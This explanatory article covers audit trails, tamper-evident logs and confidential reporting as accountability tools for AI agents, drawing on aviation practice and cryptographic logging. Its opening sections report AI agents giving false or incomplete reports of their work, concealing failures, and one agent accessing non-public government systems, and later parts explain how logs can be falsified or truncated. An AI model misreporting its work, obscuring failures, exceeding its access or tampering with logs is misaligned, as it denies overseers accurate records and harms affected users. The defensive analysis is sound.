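# Audit trails, immutable event logs and protected review channels as accountability mechanisms for deployed AI systems

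## How failures get hidden and what a record can do about it

Investigators use audit trails, event logs and protected reporting channels to establish what a machine or organisation did, usually after something has gone wrong. Most of these methods come from aviation, nuclear power, finance and web security. Engineers and lawmakers are now adapting them to artificial intelligence, especially to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions such as sending messages, changing files and issuing payments. The operator of such a system is the company or public body that runs it, even if another organisation built it. For example, a bank that uses another firm's language model for its help desk is the operator of that help desk.

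An agent normally ends a job with a short written report, and many users see little else of what it did. These reports are often wrong. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models a set of file-review jobs, all small enough to fit in the models' working memory. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading, either claiming a full review or not mentioning the unopened files. Agents that made false claims missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

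### Who hides a failure, and how

Either the AI system or its operator may conceal a failure, and the system may do so without intending to deceive. Smyth and colleagues checked only whether each report matched the transcript, which records the actions and tool results of one agent run. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, made a similar comparison for simulated customer service. In one run, an airline agent told a customer "refund of $686 processed to your card" when the database held no such refund. Confident false reports like this made up 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs. Most runs succeeded, so the 616 false reports make up about 6% of all runs in the collection.

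There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 10.3% of the reports concerned an agent that misstated what it had done. This is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents in general do this. Deliberate concealment appears to be less common, though Anthropic reported in April 2026 "active obfuscation in rare cases" by earlier versions of its Claude Mythos Preview model.

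Operators may hide failures to avoid liability, cost or embarrassment, and they can also be slow to report them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking for public figures on medicine spending broke into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI told the agency in charge, Services Australia, on September 10. TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* gives two dates for OpenAI's discovery, July and mid-August, so the delay was at least about four weeks. OpenAI has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The people who could repair the weakness did not have OpenAI's evidence of it until September, though this does not prove concealment.

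An AI agent and its operator can each hide a failure in three ways. They can alter a record afterward, fail to make it (which includes entering a false record instead of the true one), or leave an accurate record in place but keep it from anyone who would act on it. An agent does the third when its report omits an error that is plainly visible on page 300 of the transcript, and an operator does it by treating the transcript as confidential.

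### What the terms mean

*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) defines a log as a record of the events within an organisation's computing assets. Each entry describes one event, which is any observable occurrence. Here, an *event log* means a time-ordered log of what a system did, written as it happens. For an agent, a useful event log has an entry for each instruction it received, each tool it used, and each result that came back.

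From here on, an *audit trail* means an event log that also records who approved or changed what, and that the operator keeps so that someone else can check it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines an audit trail as a chronological record good enough to reconstruct and examine a transaction from inception to result. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) includes approvals and waivers, with the reasons for them. It gives the example of an invented bank whose mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable loan. To investigate, the bank must know which version of the model was running, with which settings, who approved its release, and whether anyone pushed through an emergency fix. Banks and hospitals often keep these facts in separate configuration files, testing tools and email threads.

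A record is *tamper-evident* if its design lets a checker detect later changes. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) extends the definition to deletions and gaps. Designers usually achieve this with cryptographic fingerprints. An *immutable* or append-only record accepts new entries but does not allow old ones to be changed or deleted. Neither term means that tampering is impossible, and Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists "tamper-proof" among the claims that no set of records can establish. AI agents may also tamper with the logs themselves, a threat that designers of older logging systems did not have to consider. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that resist tampering by agent systems.

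A record has *integrity* if its entries have not changed since they were written, and *completeness* if it contains everything it should. People outside auditing often confuse the two, and much unwarranted reassurance depends on that confusion. Auditors of company accounts make a related distinction. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's American standard on audit evidence, separates managers' assertion that the recorded transactions occurred from their assertion that none are missing.

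Zhao illustrates the difference for agents with an invented case. A firm's agent keeps a signed log of the emails with attachments that it sends outside the firm. The signature is valid, and the log contains three emails for the month. The firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing message must pass through, recorded four such emails from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The valid signature can't establish which of these happened, because it covers only the entries that exist.

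*Custody* refers to who holds the record and who controls access to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build an agent's logging and deployers set up its protection against tampering. This gives much of the responsibility for the log to the party it might embarrass. One remedy is a *witness*, an outside party that keeps a copy or fingerprint of the log so that the log's owner cannot rewrite it unnoticed.

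The other two safeguards concern what people do with records. A *contradiction queue* is a list of cases in which two accounts that should agree do not. Each case stays open until an independent reviewer closes it and gives a reason. The term is not established, but the practice is old and goes by names such as reconciliation exceptions and discrepancy reports. A *protected review channel* is a way to report a problem to someone able to act on it, with protections against punishing the person who reports or suppressing the report. Employees and outside evaluators can use such a channel, and in some recent designs an AI system can too.

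### A $400 refund

Suppose a customer returns a $40 kettle to an online shop. The shop's customer-service agent has the payment system refund $400, but closes the conversation with the report "$40 refunded". The shop's order database correctly shows $400. Three weeks later, a manager changes that entry to $40 to make the quarter's error count look better, so the database now matches the agent's false report.

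Suppose first that the software carrying the agent's instructions to the payment system writes a tamper-evident log. The log has an entry for $400. The manager's edit to the order database doesn't change that entry, and a check would reveal any edit to the log itself. But nothing in the log indicates that $400 was a mistake. The entry is one valid payment among thousands, and it goes unnoticed until someone has a reason to look. The log also won't show who edited the database, unless the shop logs database changes too.

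A log's accuracy also depends on what writes it. In most agent products this is the harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one harness write false records in 28 runs and protect them with a chain of cryptographic fingerprints. The chain verified every time. If the harness in the shop had logged "$40 refunded" from the start, the chain would have preserved the wrong figure. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software.

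The usefulness of a contradiction queue depends largely on how often the shop compares its records. If it compares agents' reports with the order database every night, the mismatch between $40 and $400 opens a case on the evening of the refund. Only an independent reviewer can close that case, so the manager cannot remove it by changing the database three weeks later. If the shop compares them once a quarter, the two figures already match by then and no case opens. A comparison with the payment company's monthly statement would still find the error, since neither the agent nor the manager writes that statement. Advani's results fit this. In a third set of simulated tasks, telephone and internet support, the customer could check the outcome independently, and false reports of success fell to 3% of failures. But this setting also differed from the others in other ways, and Advani asks for more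 such settings before anyone treats the check as the cause. A queue also cannot catch a mistake that all the records share. If the customer had never been entitled to a refund but every system correctly recorded the $40 paid, no case would open.

Now suppose the shop has only a protected review channel. A clerk in the accounts department saw the manager change the figure and reports it to the head of internal audit. The channel can bring out things that may not appear in any record, such as the manager's reasons or an instruction to the clerk to keep quiet. But somebody has to notice the problem and be willing to report it. The agent could in principle report its own error, though an agent that has just written "$40 refunded" has probably not detected one. The clerk would also have trouble proving the claim, because two company records show $40 and the clerk has only memory to contradict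 them. With the payment log, an auditor could confirm the same report in a few minutes.

### Four questions to ask of any scheme

The example gives four questions that apply to any arrangement of logs, queues and channels:

1. Was the event recorded?
2. Was the record changed?
3. Is anything missing?
4. Did someone with power to act read it?

People can check whether an event was recorded only if they already know or suspect that it happened, as with a particular refund. A record can be missing without any wrongdoing. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified release of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks. In 19 of 28 runs in one series, it rejected some of the model's replies, for instance because a reply contained several tool calls at once, and saved neither the replies nor its rejections. The records from those runs contained nothing false and appeared complete.

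Careful reading is a poor way to find out whether a record has changed. Dai and colleagues took 115 agent records, made one small, plausible change to a copy of each, and asked AI and human readers to judge the originals and copies separately. One AI examiner flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies. A scheme therefore needs a mechanical test for changes, and preferably a witness who holds something to check the record against.

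Finding missing entries is harder, and Zhao gives a short proof of why. The proof compares two versions of the same month. In the first, the agent made two refunds, both with a manager's approval. In the second, it also made a third without approval and left it out of its log. The logs are identical, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same answer for both months. "All refunds had approval" is wrong for the second month and "some did not" is wrong for the first, so a rule that never errs can only answer that the matter is undecidable. Signatures don't help, since both logs carry valid ones. The solution is a record written by someone other than the agent and its team, and the proof assumes that this writer is accurate and beyond their control.

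Dai and colleagues tested such a record by logging, from outside the harness, its traffic with the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. They then checked this log against the harness's own record, and the harness's record against the log. On 84 runs for which they had fixed the rules beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and flagged none of the unaltered records. It could not check the content of the last tool output in a run, because that output never goes back to the model and the outside log holds only a code for whether the program succeeded.

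The remaining question is whether someone with the power to act will read the record, which depends more on the organisation than on its engineers. Advani's results are evidence against relying only on another AI model to read it. Five AI judges, under several sets of instructions, tried to tell false reports of success from true ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, largely because they took confident closing language as evidence that the job was done. A simple statistical filter trained on word patterns reached 0.83, which is good enough to decide which cases a person should look at first. That person then has to work out what happened, because, as Ojewale and colleagues point out, an audit trail establishes the order of events but leaves their causes to interpretation. The reader also needs the authority to suspend the agent, correct the account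 or tell the people affected, and should not be the manager who changed the figure.

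## Flight recorders and confidential reports in aviation

Aviation has used two of these safeguards for decades. Airliners carry recorders that run without the crew's help, and American pilots who make a mistake can report it to an agency that has no power to punish them. The two safeguards developed separately, after different accidents.

### The recorder and who controls it

In 1953 David Warren, a fuel chemist at Australia's Aeronautical Research Laboratories, joined a panel investigating why the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, kept crashing. The panel had little evidence except wreckage. BBC's *This little-known inventor has probably saved your life* traces Warren's idea for a cockpit recorder that could survive a crash to a pocket dictation machine at a trade fair the week before. With such a recorder in every cockpit, investigators would at least know what the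 pilots had said and heard. The prototype stored four hours of speech and eight hours of instrument readings on steel wire, according to Museums Victoria's *The Black Box Flight Recorder*, and it erased old speech to make room for new.

Few people in Australia wanted the flight recorder. The civil aviation department saw little immediate use for it, and the pilots' federation said no plane would take off "with Big Brother listening". Then in 1960 an airliner crashed into the sea near Mackay, Queensland, killing 29 people. The judge who led the inquiry ruled that Australian aircraft must carry voice and data recorders. Australia became the first country to require cockpit voice recorders, though the ruling took three more years to become law.

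Airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores instrument readings, such as altitude and airspeed. The cockpit voice recorder usually has a microphone in the panel above the two pilots, which picks up their conversation and radio calls as well as engine noise, stall warnings and the sound of the landing gear. Investigators can use these sounds to work out the engine speed, the aircraft's speed and the timing of events, according to the preamble to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026).

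The voice recorder starts when the aircraft powers up and normally stops when the power goes off, so no one in the crew has to decide that a flight is worth recording. This matters because, after an accident, the pilots may be dead or have careers to protect, and the airline may face lawsuits. However, the recorder is not fully independent of the airline or the pilots. It belongs to the aircraft's owner, which may be the airline, and the pilots can stop it by pulling its circuit breaker.

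After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates US air accidents, usually takes custody of the recorder and reads it in its own laboratory. Airlines must notify the board immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as when an aircraft has to act to avoid hitting another aircraft, a vehicle or a person that should not be on the runway. Federal law also lets the board's investigators enter accident sites, inspect records and subpoena testimony and evidence. The board then determines a probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. For more than three decades it has asked the FAA to require child seats for passengers under two, and the FAA has consistently declined.

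The NTSB is separate from the FAA and can therefore criticise it. *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (NTSB, 2025) names the FAA's ineffective surveillance of Boeing as a contributing cause of the accident. Some proposals for investigating AI accidents copy this separation between investigator and regulator.

The law also bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit audio, though the agency must release the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. The FAA may not use the recording to fine a pilot or act against the pilot's licence.

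Many pilots consider these limits too weak. When the FAA proposed longer recordings in December 2023, 37 commenters raised privacy concerns. Some feared leaks. Others, including the Teamsters union, expected pilots to talk less freely if their employer might listen, which would be dangerous because crews depend on open talk to coordinate. A longer recording also captures earlier flights unrelated to the accident. The Independent Pilots Association added that some countries have used cockpit recordings in criminal cases, contrary to international rules.

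The FAA replied that the value to investigators outweighs these concerns, and that nobody has reported it misusing or leaking a recording. That reply covers only recordings in the FAA's possession. The FAA returns recorders to their owners when it has finished with them, and it has no authority over what an airline then does with the audio. It advised pilots to raise this with the airlines, so it largely did not address the fear of being overheard by an employer.

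### From two hours of audio to twenty-five

On January 5, 2024, Alaska Airlines flight 1282 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off the aircraft. The crew landed safely, with eight people slightly injured. The flight data survived, but the voice recorder stored only the most recent two hours of sound and kept running after the landing. Under the airline's manual, the pilots should have pulled its circuit breaker as soon as possible, but they didn't. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told reporters that a maintenance team went out to do it "right at about the two-hour mark", according to Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (2024). By then the recorder had overwritten the audio of the flight.

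Because of the loss, the NTSB could not fully explain why the captain and a flight attendant had tried several times to speak over the aircraft's internal phone during the emergency without success. It could not determine whether anything besides the noise was to blame, so it could not tell whether equipment, procedures or training needed to change.

Investigators also had no record of the door plug being opened at the factory, because no one had made one. Boeing workers had opened it so that nearby rivets could be repaired, which meant removing the four bolts that held it in place. Company rules required a removal record, which would have prompted an inspection after the plug was closed. Without that record, nobody inspected the plug, and the aircraft left the factory without the bolts. None of the door team on duty said they knew who had opened it. A cockpit recorder works without any decision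 by the crew, but the factory record depended on a worker knowing that this unusual job required a form, and Boeing's instructions on this had caused problems for at least ten years.

A two-hour loop works well for the sort of accident Warren had in mind, because a crash cuts the power and the recorder stops with the last two hours intact. After a near miss, the aircraft lands and may take off again, and the recorder soon overwrites the evidence. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew cleared to land on a runway at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead. They descended to about 100 feet and flew over two other aircraft before climbing away. The recorder had overwritten the approach before Air Canada officials learned how serious the event was. In *Extended Duration Cockpit Voice Recorders* (2018), the NTSB asked for 25-hour recorders on new and existing aircraft. Between then and early 2025,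 overwritten audio hampered 22 more of its investigations, including the one into flight 1282. Ten of them concerned runway incursions.

Since 2021 European rules have required 25 hours on newly built aircraft weighing more than 27 tonnes. The United States followed in stages. Congress passed a law in May 2024, and the FAA issued its final rule on February 2, 2026. The requirement now applies as follows:

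| Aircraft | 25-hour recorder required |
|---|---|
| New aircraft flown by scheduled airlines, or designed for airline use with 30 or more seats | If built on or after May 16, 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of 27 tonnes or more, with 29 or fewer seats | If built on or after February 2, 2027 |
| Lighter new aircraft outside the airline category that must carry a voice recorder | If built on or after February 2, 2029 |
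| Airliners already in service | By May 16, 2030, under the 2024 law |

The FAA left existing aircraft out of its own rule, partly because of cost. A 25-hour recorder adds at most about $5,200 to the price of a new aircraft, but replacing the recorders in 23,273 existing aircraft at $25,000 each would cost about $582 million. The NTSB thinks the number is closer to 13,500. Until the 2030 deadline, an older airliner may legally fly with a two-hour recorder, and the audio of a near miss will survive only if someone recognises the event and stops the recording in time.

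### The warning that did not reach TWA

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. They misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet, which was safe only later in the approach. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia about 25 miles from the airport. All 92 people on board died, according to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*. Investigators found that the approach chart showed the altitude limits poorly and that air traffic terms had confused the crew.

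They also found that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had flown the same approach, made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had recently started an internal programme for anonymous safety reports, and its pilots used it to report that the chart was ambiguous. Other United pilots were then told about the problem, and so was the FAA, according to *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), in NASA's newsletter CALLBACK. The warning never reached TWA's pilots, because there was no accepted way to pass it to other airlines. The FAA said that it did not know what to do with the information, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

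In May 1975 the FAA announced a confidential reporting programme of its own. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, so a pilot who reported a mistake to it would be admitting it to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore turned to NASA, which does aviation research and has no enforcement powers over pilots. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), an FAA circular to the industry, announced that NASA would receive and analyse the reports from April 15, 1976. The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and grants the immunity, while NASA sets the system's policy and runs it.

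### What happens to a report

Anyone can file a report, online or on paper, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. It can describe a hazard, such as a confusing sign at an airport, or the reporter's own breach of the rules. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how reports are handled. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If it describes a dangerous situation, they can send an alert without identifying details to an organisation able to correct it. An analyst may also phone the reporter to clarify something, which would be impossible if reports were anonymous from the start.

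NASA then removes the details that identify the reporter. The identification strip at the top of the paper form carries the reporter's name and address and the date NASA received the report. NASA returns the strip to the reporter and deletes its own copy of those details. Analysts choose some reports for fuller study and put versions without identifying information into a public database, where a generic airport called ZZZ replaces the real one. They then destroy the originals. Under the programme's rules, the FAA may not seek information that might reveal a reporter's identity, and NASA may not release it to the FAA.

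The strip is the pilot's proof of having reported. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace by mistake and the FAA finds out from radar. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot lacked the necessary qualification or competence.
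- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date on which the pilot knew or should have known about it.

A finding of violation can still stand, so the protection is narrower than the word "immunity" suggests. It also differs from whistleblower law, which deals mainly with people who report the wrongdoing of others. The policy excludes accidents, so it encourages reports of events that ended safely, for which cockpit audio is most likely to be lost. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

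The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and the total has passed 2.3 million, according to NASA's CALLBACK (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and NASA issued 36 alerts. Over fifty years NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports.

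NASA cannot order a correction, so the usefulness of an alert depends on the response. In 2023, for example, it warned the FAA about a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, near a radio beacon called Gipper. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for the loop, which someone who saw only one chart could have missed. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and said that corrected charts should follow by October 5.

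### What changed in Denmark

Danish air traffic controllers had also been failing to report mistakes. Many of the unreported incidents were losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* attributes the underreporting to fear of punishment, especially among controllers who were partly at fault. In 2000 the chairman of the controllers' association described the problem on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee took it up.

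The resulting law came into force in August 2001. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) describes its three main changes. Reporting became compulsory, and the authorities could no longer disclose reports or prosecute people on the basis of what they had reported. To get immunity, a controller must report within 72 hours, and the immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law also made it an offence to reveal a reporter's identity or to fail to report.

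At Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, the reports go into a locked compartment that only safety investigators can open. The investigators may give a reporter's name to management only if the case involves doubtful competence, gross negligence, or alcohol or drugs. The company can still retrain a controller or withdraw the controller's certification, but only for safety, not as punishment.

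Naviair received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to GAIN, an international network for sharing aviation safety information. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the 15 earlier reports all appear to have concerned losses of separation, while the new rules also covered events such as departures from procedure and failures of radar or radio equipment. Reports of losses of separation rose about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Pilots, who had already been filing a similar kind of report before the reform, filed more than 75% more.

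The threefold rise in reports after the reform is good evidence that people had been withholding them. The only other explanation is that dangerous encounters over Denmark tripled within a year, which is unlikely. The count cannot show which part of the reform made the difference, because the legal duty, the confidentiality and the immunity arrived together, along with a briefing campaign at Naviair. It also cannot show whether flying became safer, because the number of reports can rise with the number of incidents or with people's willingness to admit to them. The Swiss regulator, FOCA, processed 14,972 reports in 2025 and attributes the rise since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture. That may well be right, but an increase in incidents could have produced the same total.

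A Dutch case makes fear of punishment a more convincing explanation for the earlier silence in Denmark. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a take-off at Amsterdam when they saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors brought a case against three controllers, who were found partly to blame but not punished. Controllers' incident reports then fell by half, according to the aviation journalist Moxon. This is another before-and-after count with the same weaknesses, but here the threat of punishment grew and reports fell.

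### Why reports cannot give accident rates

Voluntary reports cannot show how often accidents or near misses happen, because a rate requires a full count of events and a measure of exposure, such as the number of flights. Nobody knows how many events go unreported, and NASA states in its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports it receives. Pilots who want protection from a fine also have a reason to report that others lack. The yearly number of reports can change for reasons unrelated to safety. It fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

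The reporting system exists to find hazards, and one good report can be enough to do that. United's report showed that a competent crew could misread the Dulles chart and nearly hit a mountain, which was reason enough to warn everyone else and correct the chart, no matter how many crews had misread it. An analyst can also check such a report against the chart itself, whatever the reporter's motives.

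This reply is weaker when a regulator has to decide which of many known hazards to deal with first. That decision depends partly on how often each hazard occurs, and pilots may report a hazard often only because they notice it easily or have a strong incentive to report it. To measure frequency, regulators need data that doesn't depend on anyone choosing to report, such as radar tracks or the readings that airlines routinely download from their aircraft. Such data can show how often aircraft came too close together, but often not why. Naviair's investigators therefore follow up each reported loss of separation with radar and voice recordings, and interview the controllers involved.

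## Logs that reveal when they have been altered

Anyone who controls a computer can change a line in an ordinary log file without leaving a trace. Since about 1990, cryptographers have developed ways to detect such changes. An outsider who kept a few dozen characters computed from the original log can use these methods to check whether today's version still matches it.

### Fingerprints in the newspaper

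*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts from the inventor's laboratory notebook. Its pages are sewn in and numbered, none are left blank, and a notary or manager signs it regularly. Tampering damages the paper, and the signature makes a second person a witness. Someone can change a digital file without leaving a mark on the disk, so its protection has to come from the data itself.

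One simple arrangement is to leave a copy of each document with a time-stamping service, which records the date. But the service could read the documents, would have to store them all, and might lose or damage some. It could also put a false date on a document for a dishonest client.

A hash function solves the problems of privacy and storage. It is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which serves as the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 256 bits (32 bytes), usually displayed as 64 characters. Its hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A computer can calculate a hash almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to an unknown file. Short entries such as refund amounts are an exception, because someone can hash every likely figure and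 see which one matches. Nobody knows how to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, either. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible files than possible hashes, but finding one by trial would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, a 39-digit number.

The client sends the service only a hash of the document, so the service never sees the document itself. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it as a certificate, so it has nothing to store. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A dishonest service can still sign a false date.

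Haber and Stornetta proposed putting part of each certificate into the next one. To backdate a document from Friday to Tuesday, the service would need the document's hash to appear in the next certificate issued on Tuesday, but another client already holds that certificate, and it contains a different hash. A suspicious person can ask that client to show it, then ask the next client for theirs, and so on. The service could cheat only by inventing a chain of false certificates longer than anyone would check.

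Publishing a hash makes even that impractical. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, proposed combining all the hashes from a given period into one and printing it in a newspaper advertisement, which libraries would keep on microfilm. Haber (1994), in *coming soon*, a message posted online, reported that the inventors had printed a hash among the public notices in the Sunday New York Times every week for more than two years. To change the record, a forger would have had to alter newspapers in homes and libraries across the country.

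The 1991 paper also proposed a use closer to an audit trail. A company could hash every document it creates in a day, list the hashes in a daily log, and have the log time-stamped that evening. Some of the documents may later prove incriminating, but by the time anyone knows which ones, it is too late to alter them undetected. On the day of the $400 refund, for example, nobody knew that the figure would matter, and the shop manager changed it to $40 only three weeks later. The daily log would also show if a listed document had disappeared. It could show that a document had existed by that evening, but not that its contents were true.

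Hash functions can also become insecure over time. Haber and Stornetta gave MD4 as an example of a practical hash function, and researchers have since broken it. Old records therefore need to be time-stamped again with a newer function before the old one is broken. The 1991 paper suggested renewing only the certificate. Bayer and colleagues corrected this, because someone who can break the old function could attach a different document to the same certificate, so the new time-stamp has to cover both the document and its certificate.

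### Changing entry 5 of 8

A hash chain applies the same idea to a log. Suppose a shop's refund log has eight entries. The software hashes entry 1 to get link 1, then hashes link 1 together with entry 2 to get link 2, and continues in the same way:

link 5 = hash(link 4, entry 5)

Each link therefore depends on all the entries up to that point. The table uses invented four-character links to show what happens if the manager changes entry 5 from $400 to $40.

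| Entry | Original link | Link recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09ab | 09ab |
| 3 | d4f2 | d4f2 |
| 4 | 3e80 | 3e80 |
| 5 | 91c6 | b25d |
| 6 | 5fa3 | 08e7 |
| 7 | c27b | f91a |
| 8 | 4d16 | a63c |

If the manager edits the entry but leaves the links alone, anyone who recalculates link 5 will get b25d where the file has 91c6. A more careful manager would also recalculate links 5 to 8. Hashing requires no secret, so the manager can do this in a fraction of a second, and the file will then be internally consistent.

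The careful manager gets caught only if someone else has a copy of an original link from entry 5 or later. An accountant who wrote down 4d16 on the day of the last entry can recalculate the chain, get a63c, and know that something has changed, but not which entry. Copies of several links would narrow it down, since an unchanged link 4 and a changed link 5 point to entry 5.

### Destroying old keys

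Some machines can't send out a link after every entry. A cash machine or electronic wallet, for example, may contact its bank only occasionally, and an intruder who gets in between two contacts could rewrite everything since the last one. Giving the machine a secret key usually doesn't prevent this. The machine can use the key to calculate a message authentication code, a short tag for each entry that nobody can produce without the key, but an intruder who takes over the machine usually gets the key too and can then make valid tags for false entries.

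In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed that a log should have *forward integrity*, which means that an intruder who obtains today's key still cannot falsify yesterday's entries. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit them with the first definition of this property for audit logs. Their method was to keep changing the key and to number the entries. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combined changing keys with a hash chain:

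1. Before the log opens, the logging machine and a trusted computer elsewhere agree on a secret starting key, key 1.
2. The machine writes entry 1, calculates the first link of the chain, and uses key 1 to make a tag for that link.
3. It hashes key 1 to get key 2, then permanently erases key 1.
4. It uses key 2 for the next entry, and so on.

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine after it has finished with entry 6. The intruder finds key 7 and can hash it to get keys 8 and 9. But changing entry 5 would require a new tag made with key 5, and the intruder has no practical way to reverse the hash function to get key 5 from key 7. The trusted computer still has key 1, so it can calculate every later key and check every tag. However, if the intruder arrives before the machine has erased the key for the latest entry, that entry is unprotected.

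The scheme also encrypts each entry under its own key, so the intruder cannot read the earlier entries either. The trusted computer can give an auditor the keys to certain kinds of entry, which lets the auditor read those entries but not alter them undetected.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that their scheme cannot protect entries written after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. It also cannot stop an intruder from deleting entries, which would require write-only hardware. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not erase the record. They also say the scheme is unnecessary if the machine has a fast, permanent connection to the trusted computer, because it can send each entry there.

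Ten years later Ma and Tsudik showed that an intruder could also delete entries from the end of the log without detection. Suppose the log has eight entries and the intruder erases the last three. The first five still have correct links and tags, and the trusted computer has no record that there were more. The intruder cannot add a new entry 6, since the machine has destroyed key 6, so the log has to stop there. If the machine wrote an entry every minute, the trusted computer could detect that the entries had stopped. But most machines write to a log only when something happens, so a log with no new entries looks normal. The weakness is serious because an intruder wants to erase the most recent entries, which may show how the break-in happened.

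Ma and Tsudik's solution was to merge all the tags into one. After each entry, the machine combines the new tag with the running total and destroys the separate tags and the old total. An intruder who cuts the log back to five entries would need the total as it stood after entry 5, which the machine has already destroyed.

All these schemes assume that the machine can be trusted until someone breaks into it. An operator that wants to falsify its own log does not need to break in and can keep a copy of key 1 from the beginning.

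### Proofs from a tree of hashes

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a design in which the log's owner is never trusted and must keep proving its honesty to outside auditors. A hash chain would make this impractical, because an auditor who wants to connect an old entry to the latest link needs everything in between. Crosby and Wallach calculated that for a typical entry in a log of 80 million, the owner might have to send 800 megabytes. Their prototype could prove the same thing with 3 kilobytes.

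It does so with a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Bayer and colleagues had already used such trees for time-stamping in 1992, comparing them to a knockout tournament. For eight refunds, the software hashes each entry, then joins the eight hashes in neighbouring pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. Two more rounds reduce the four to a single hash, the *tree head*, which changes if any entry changes.

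An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the tree. Suppose an auditor has the tree head and wants to check entry 5, the $400 refund:

1. The auditor hashes entry 5.
2. The owner supplies the hash of entry 6. The auditor combines the two to get the hash for entries 5 and 6.
3. The owner supplies the hash for entries 7 and 8, which gives the auditor the hash for entries 5 to 8.
4. The owner supplies the hash for entries 1 to 4. The auditor combines it with the hash for entries 5 to 8 and compares the result with the tree head.

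The proof is three hashes, or 96 bytes, and the auditor has not seen any of the other refunds. If entry 5 had been changed to $40, the owner would have to find substitute hashes that led to the same tree head, which would require breaking the hash function.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one round to the tournament, and so one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or about 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A billion entries would need about 30 hashes.

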